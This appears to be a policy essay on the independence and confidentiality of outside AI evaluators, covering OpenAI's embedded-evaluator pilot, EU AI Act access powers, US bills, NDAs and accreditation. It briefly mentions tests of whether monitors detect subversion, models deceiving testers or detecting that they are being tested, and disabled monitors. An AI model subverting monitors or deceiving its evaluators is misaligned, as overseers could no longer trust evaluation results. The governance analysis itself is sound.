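*The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its partners in the pilot, for over \$5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour. But an evaluator that a developer might buy has an extra reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Mowshowitz hints at this when he invites readers to draw their own conclusions about motives.

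American critics have also attacked evaluators for being too close to the AI safety movement. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties questioned a federal plan to fund outside safety research without an open competition, and complained that findings in the field were often self-referential. News reports connected the letter with RAND and its funding from donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much AI safety work. In 2024, the government's new AI safety institute hired Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and then founded ARC, which METR grew out of. Some staff at the institute's parent agency reportedly objected to his links with effective altruism.

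Ties such as a shared funder or a former employer make a second opinion worth less. Two evaluators with the same donors, training and friends may make the same mistakes, or be reluctant to embarrass each other, so adding the second raises $c$ by less than it seems to. Such ties don't make a finding wrong, and few people learn to test advanced models without having worked for an AI company or in safety research.

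In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on these problems, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that no AI company own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on findings. They also asked companies to host several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Some signatories run evaluation organisations, including Transluce and AVERI, so they were partly describing the terms they would like to work under.

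### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

Under the contracts that OpenAI quoted in November 2025, outside evaluators needed written approval before publishing their research. The contracts treated their own terms and any results from unreleased models as confidential. An evaluator that found a serious danger before a launch therefore needed OpenAI's permission to warn the public. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reported evaluators' findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant".

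The embedded pilot gives evaluators more freedom. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI will see it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

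Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on tests, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence but can't object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. It calls this right to describe the conditions and limits it works under "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement.

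Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from employees' statements. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, which is unrelated to the signed reports from enclaves. The rule protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks, but it also lets the company block publication of a true statement when there is no record to support it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

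OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's September principles for outside assessments included this delay and the right to request redactions. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay, with good reason. If METR had published the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring before Anthropic repaired it, an attacker could have used the report to exploit it. But a delay without a deadline can keep a finding from the public indefinitely. If a repair takes 90 days and the developer replaces its model every three months, the public will read about a model that is already being replaced.

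OpenAI's published protocols for the pilot also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before taking a job that could conflict with their last one. Such a wait can keep secrets from rivals, and it can also protect an assessor's honesty if it rules out an immediate job at the company being assessed.

The terms that Transluce and Apollo have disclosed meet some of the open letter's conditions better than others.

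| What the signatories asked for | What the disclosed terms provide |
|---|---|
| Evaluators control their own reports | Transluce does, apart from redactions and results on internal-only models |
| Redactions only to protect a few critical interests, and within a time limit | OpenAI can request redaction of any non-public information; for Apollo, not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Direct contact with the board's oversight body | Transluce can reach the committee if talks with OpenAI's staff fail, and the committee gets the full report |
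| Candid private talks with relevant staff | Apollo can talk to approved staff, and needs OpenAI's involvement for others |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Transluce lists no such protection among its terms |

OpenAI can also screen the people Transluce sends, on the stated grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are reasonable, and they would not justify rejecting a specialist for being difficult, as Enron did with Bass. But an outsider could find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had rejected someone on those grounds or for being difficult.

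### Believing a report without its evidence

Redacting a report lowers the developer's risk of a leak, but it can move a trust cost from the developer to the public. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model, or a legislator deciding whether to regulate it, has to believe a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Other researchers can't check the reasoning either, so they are less likely to catch a mistake or a softened finding. In the formula for trust cost, $p_L$ falls and $p_F$ may rise.

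The damage depends on whether readers know what is missing. Suppose that one model in five has a serious problem. An evaluator that publishes everything gives a clean report to 90% of the sound models and, because no test is perfect, to 30% of the flawed ones. A reader who sees a clean report can then work out the chance that the model is flawed:

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.3}{0.2\times 0.3+0.8\times 0.9}\approx 7.7\%.$$

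Now suppose redactions and missing records allow 70% of flawed models to get a clean report. If nobody mentions the restrictions, the chance that a model with a clean report is flawed is 16%, only slightly below the 20% the reader started with.

But suppose the evaluator can state when the restrictions affected its conclusions. Of every 100 flawed models, 70 get a clean report, and the evaluator includes such a statement in 30 of those reports. Of every 100 sound models, 90 get a clean report, and nine of those reports include the statement.

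| Clean report the reader sees | Chance that the model is flawed |
|---|---|
| All evidence published | 7.7% |
| Restrictions kept secret | 16% |
| Evaluator says the restrictions made no important difference | 11% |
| Evaluator says the restrictions affected its conclusions | 45% |

In this example, disclosing the limits restores most of the report's value when the evaluator says they did not harm the evaluation. When the evaluator says they did, the disclosure turns a misleading clean report into a warning. The figures are invented, but the reasoning supports Apollo's insistence on being able to explain its conditions. It also suggests that the right to describe limits matters more than winning an argument over one redacted chart.

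Constantin reports that OpenAI wants each safety claim to be specific and testable against evidence, with its conditions, assumptions and limits spelled out. Even if the attacks used in a test stay secret, a reader can learn more from "the monitors caught 95% of these attacks on this model" than from "the monitors are effective".

Outside evaluation doesn't work if readers mistake the evaluators' access for a finding. A developer can truthfully announce that six outsiders spent four months in its offices, and the announcement will sound reassuring whatever they found. Brookings makes this point in the title of its article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. Access becomes evidence only when the evaluator uses it to test a claim and can tell others the result. This matters politically because OpenAI has argued, as Faisal reports, that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside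 evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

A confidential reader can do some of the checking on the public's behalf. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, so it could notice if a redaction had removed the most important one. The public would then have to trust the committee to object. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is part of the foundation's board. Each additional reader could also leak sensitive material, so Hurel and colleagues' advice to limit who holds it applies here too.

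Disclosing a limit on publication helps readers least when the limit covers a whole subject. Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Readers know that these results will be missing, but they can't tell from the public report whether the results would have changed their minds. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its testers, it could tell OpenAI and the committee, but not the public.

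## Laws, contracts and accreditation

OpenAI could limit what Transluce publishes because the pilot was voluntary, and an evaluator that refused the terms would have had no access. Rules can replace some of this bargaining. A law can require a developer to give an evaluator access to its systems, a contract or a law can penalize an evaluator that leaks, and an accreditation body can vouch for an evaluator that neither the developer nor the public knows.

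### Europe's power to demand access

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission two powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under the milder one, the Commission can request the technical documents a provider must already keep, plus any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is obeying the Act (Springlex's copy of the Act, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

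Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission test a model if the documents don't provide enough information or if it wants to investigate an EU-wide risk. The Commission's *Article 92* page explains that it can appoint experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The experts must have no ties to any AI provider.

The article doesn't mention weights, but it is broad enough to cover access through a research interface, a visit to the developer's offices or a secure enclave. According to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, draft procedural rules covered weights and hosting infrastructure as well as source code. The procedural rules are now on EUR-Lex as Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. The method of access greatly affects how much trust a developer must place in the Commission, because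 the Commission would become another holder of the weights if it took a copy, but not if an official inspected them on the developer's machines.

Both powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing an information request is enough to incur one, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) points out. Let $f$ be the chance that a refusal leads to a fine and $X$ the size of the fine. A developer that cares only about its own money will open its model if

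$$fX > pL,$$

where $p$ is again the chance of a leak and $L$ the loss from one. For a developer with a turnover of \$10 billion, $X$ could be \$300 million. With the earlier figures of a 2% chance of losing \$100 million, the expected loss from a leak is \$2 million, so even a 1% chance of the full fine would be enough. If the developer valued its weights at \$10 billion, the chance of a fine would have to be about two in three.

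A small staff makes $f$ lower. The unit that uses these powers had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers, roughly one per staff member. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of the riskiest models received extra questions and that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

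In September, a Commission spokesman responded to a question about the incidents with OpenAI's agents by saying the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission had apparently not announced a test of any model under Article 92.

The EU's code of practice is more detailed about how outsiders should work. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. A signatory must have qualified outsiders test its riskiest models before release. It can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already shown to be acceptable, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. After release, a signatory must give some evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards.

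Two of the code's terms protect these evaluators directly. A signatory may not train its models on their prompts without permission, and its disclosure rules normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's pilot has similar aims, but its published terms set no such deadline. An evaluator still can't check whether a developer has trained on its questions, although one that did would now have to hide it from a regulator with the power to demand documents.

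### Pledges and bills in Washington

The US government has mostly requested access rather than required it. An executive order in June 2026 asked for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes this voluntary framework as a continuation of the commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023.

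On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

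The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

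A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit had not begun. That deadline also falls a month before the company must produce its own standards, which the auditor would presumably audit against. In September, a coalition that included the advocacy group ARI (2026) had already told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

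*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would make outside testing compulsory. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
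| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before internal or public use; most measures would start after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act would give outsiders the deepest access, because its evaluators would also test models a company uses only internally. Transluce's agreement keeps results about such models from the public. The bill's sponsors had earlier promised civil penalties and "strong government oversight and due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office.

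Hashim and colleagues don't compare the bills on confidentiality, but existing law would treat government and private testers differently. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. That law doesn't automatically cover the staff of a private verification organisation, so Congress would have to impose a similar duty on them or leave confidentiality to contracts.

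An explicit promise of secrecy also affects what a developer can recover. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that a company could claim compensation if the government disclosed trade secrets submitted under a legal guarantee of confidentiality, but not if it disclosed secrets submitted when the law gave no guarantee.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, so a confidentiality agreement couldn't keep the worst dangers from the government. But a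 model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than \$1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use outside assessors, and to report with each new frontier model how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could truthfully report that none were. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to follow much of California's text, and the act also relies more on disclosure than on compulsory outside review. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same emphasis on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports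 in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### What a confidentiality agreement can do

Most evaluators work under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which one side promises to keep the other's information secret. A good agreement defines what is confidential, who may see it and what they may use it for. It also sets a date for returning or destroying the material and a deadline for reporting a breach. If the evaluator breaks the agreement, the developer can sue for its losses or ask a court to stop further disclosure.

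The threat is weak against a small evaluator. Let $a$ be the chance that the developer can prove who leaked the material, and $K$ the most the evaluator could pay. After a leak, the evaluator can expect to pay at most

$$a \times \min(L, K).$$

If a leak costs the developer \$100 million, the evaluator has \$5 million and the chance of proof is 30%, the expected payment is \$1.5 million, or 1.5% of the loss. The evaluator would probably care more about the damage to its reputation. A developer can raise the chance of proof by giving each recipient a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. Requiring the evaluator to carry insurance raises the amount it can pay, and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the evaluator's security.

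Trade-secret law protects a developer even against people who never signed an agreement, such as a thief or a rival that knowingly uses stolen material. For this protection, US law requires the owner to have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and EU law similarly requires reasonable steps. Vetting evaluators, limiting their logins and having them sign agreements help to meet this test. A developer that gave its training code to anyone who asked might lose the protection. Some of the spending in $S$, the cost of safeguards, legal work and delay, therefore also helps preserve the developer's right to sue.

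American law lets an individual disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This exception may not protect an evaluator who reports a dangerous model, because releasing such a model isn't necessarily illegal. A duty to report dangers, like the one in Anthropic's draft, would cover that situation.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act to keep information confidential, which would include experts the Commission appoints to test a model. The article, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, protects trade secrets and source code, except in cases such as exposing misconduct in the public interest. The European Commission's *Recital 167* also lists national security and the effective implementation of the Act among the interests to protect,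 and an evaluator could argue that this covers its unpublished tests.

The duty weakens a common excuse for refusing access, that a document is a trade secret, because the officials who read it must keep it confidential. But Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists trade-secret claims among the obstacles to enforcing the Act, because companies can claim more secrecy than they are entitled to. Sorting valid claims from invalid ones takes time, and the AI Office has few people to do it.

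None of these rules can recover weights once they have been copied. After the LLaMA leak, Meta got the software site GitHub to remove a tool for downloading the model, but people had already copied the files and shared them elsewhere. A court can order a known leaker to pay damages and delete its copy, but it can't find copies on private disks or easily enforce an order abroad. A stranger who downloads the file without reason to know its origin may not have broken trade-secret law.

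Damages for breach of contract also go to the developer rather than to the people harmed by a leak. If someone uses leaked weights three years later in a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, the hospital may get nothing even if the evaluator pays the developer in full, because the hospital was not a party to the evaluator's contract. For a very dangerous model, preventing anyone from making a copy is therefore worth much more than the right to sue afterwards.

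### When prompts go to a processor

A pharmacy that sends customers' messages to a hosted classifier has duties to those customers as well as to itself. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls the pharmacy the controller, because it decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor a processor, because it acts on the pharmacy's behalf. They need a written contract under which the vendor:

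- handles the messages only on the pharmacy's documented instructions;
- keeps them secure and binds its staff to confidentiality;
- gets permission before it brings in a subcontractor;
- deletes or returns the data when the service ends;
- lets the pharmacy, or an auditor the pharmacy chooses, check that it does all this.

If the vendor decides to train its own products on the messages, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal grounds, which are hard to find for health information. An American pharmacy would need a comparable contract under the health privacy law HIPAA.

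After a breach, the vendor must tell the pharmacy "without undue delay". The pharmacy then normally has 72 hours to tell the data-protection authority, and it must also tell its customers if the breach puts them at high risk. The 72 hours start only when the pharmacy knows of the breach, so a slow vendor can delay both notices. Mixpanel, for example, took 16 days from detecting an intrusion to giving OpenAI the affected data.

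Under these duties, a company can be punished for misusing prompts as well as for leaking them, and a customer who is harmed can claim compensation from either company. But a small pharmacy can't realistically inspect a large cloud provider's data centre. The provider will usually offer a certificate from an outside auditor instead, and the pharmacy has to decide whether to believe the auditor.

### Vouching for the checker

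A certificate is more useful if readers know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues designed their four assurance levels partly to show this. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and want the most advanced companies to reach the second soon. At the second level, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's own statements and examines the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically once any of those assumptions no longer holds, because a new model or setting can make a report misleading within days.

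Because the levels describe only the audit, someone also has to assess the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. This could end developers' power over evaluators' income, but evaluators would then have a reason to please the clearinghouse.

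In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the British government favoured starting with individual assessors. It considered accrediting whole firms premature while standards for testing AI were still immature. A group of experts would draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need, and professional certification might follow. The government also called for guidance on what information assessors should get from the companies they examine.

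The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. It lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a separate research area and calls for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, backed by secure access for independent third parties. It does not settle which third parties should qualify for that access. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that better infrastructure will help only if companies have a reason to use it.

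### Who accredits the accreditor

Accreditation saves a great deal of effort. If 1,000 hospitals each had to judge 20 auditors, they would make 20,000 judgements. If an accreditation body judges the auditors instead, each hospital has to judge only that body, and the total falls to 1,020. But a careless or corrupt body can mislead all 1,000 hospitals about all 20 auditors.

An accreditor may also need to see secrets, which is another case of the recursive oversight problem. To check whether an auditor did its job, the accreditor has to read some of the auditor's notes, which can contain details of the developer's systems and the questions the auditor used. It can limit the risk by reading only a sample of the notes and doing so on the auditor's premises.

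Brundage and colleagues take as their model the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect the auditors of public companies. Former board employees who had moved to the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from someone still at the board. KPMG could then fix problems in those audits before the inspections. In 2019, it paid \$50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. The inspection lists were equivalent to an evaluator's unpublished tests, and they leaked through the kind of job move that cooling-off periods are meant to prevent.

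The board answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints its members and approves its rules. Brundage and colleagues likewise want the government to give final approval to the standards of an equivalent body for AI. This shifts the question of who oversees the overseer to the state but doesn't quite settle it, because courts, legislators, journalists and voters still have to watch the state. They can do so only if they can find out what it is doing.

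The independence and openness of the US government's AI testing were in doubt in late 2026. Hashim and colleagues expect the SAFE AI Act to give wide powers to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the successor to its AI safety institute. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. According to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026), the campaign group Protect Democracy has also sued federal agencies over how little they have revealed about their framework for testing frontier models.

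### The state as a holder of secrets

Government evaluators don't depend on developers for income, and a law can give them access that no company can withdraw. They can hold classified questions, as the NNSA does, and an official who leaks can go to prison. An agency that examines every developer can also notice a flaw that several of them share.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that AI companies should have resident examiners, as large banks and nuclear power plants do. It points out that the Pentagon stations inspectors inside its contractors' factories to watch the work as it happens, while outside researchers typically examine AI companies only after something has gone wrong.

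The strongest reason for caution is that governments have lost very dangerous material. In 2015, the US personnel agency disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the National Security Agency. Within weeks, other attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. The agency had kept the tools for its own use, but their leak harmed people outside it. Leaked weights could do the same. An agency that holds many developers' weights would also be a more attractive target than any single developer.

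A government can also have its own uses for a model. A defence ministry that receives weights for a safety test might want to keep them for military work, and the developer would find it hard to refuse a regulator that can block its next release. Officials could also be lenient with a company whose products their government depends on, or harsh with a critic of the government. Private evaluators face pressure from developers, but a developer can at least sue them without fearing for its own licence.

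The SAFE AI Act would send government evaluators to the developer, which would avoid several of these dangers because the weights stay where they are. This doesn't help with classified questions, so nuclear tests would still need a copy of the model on a government network.
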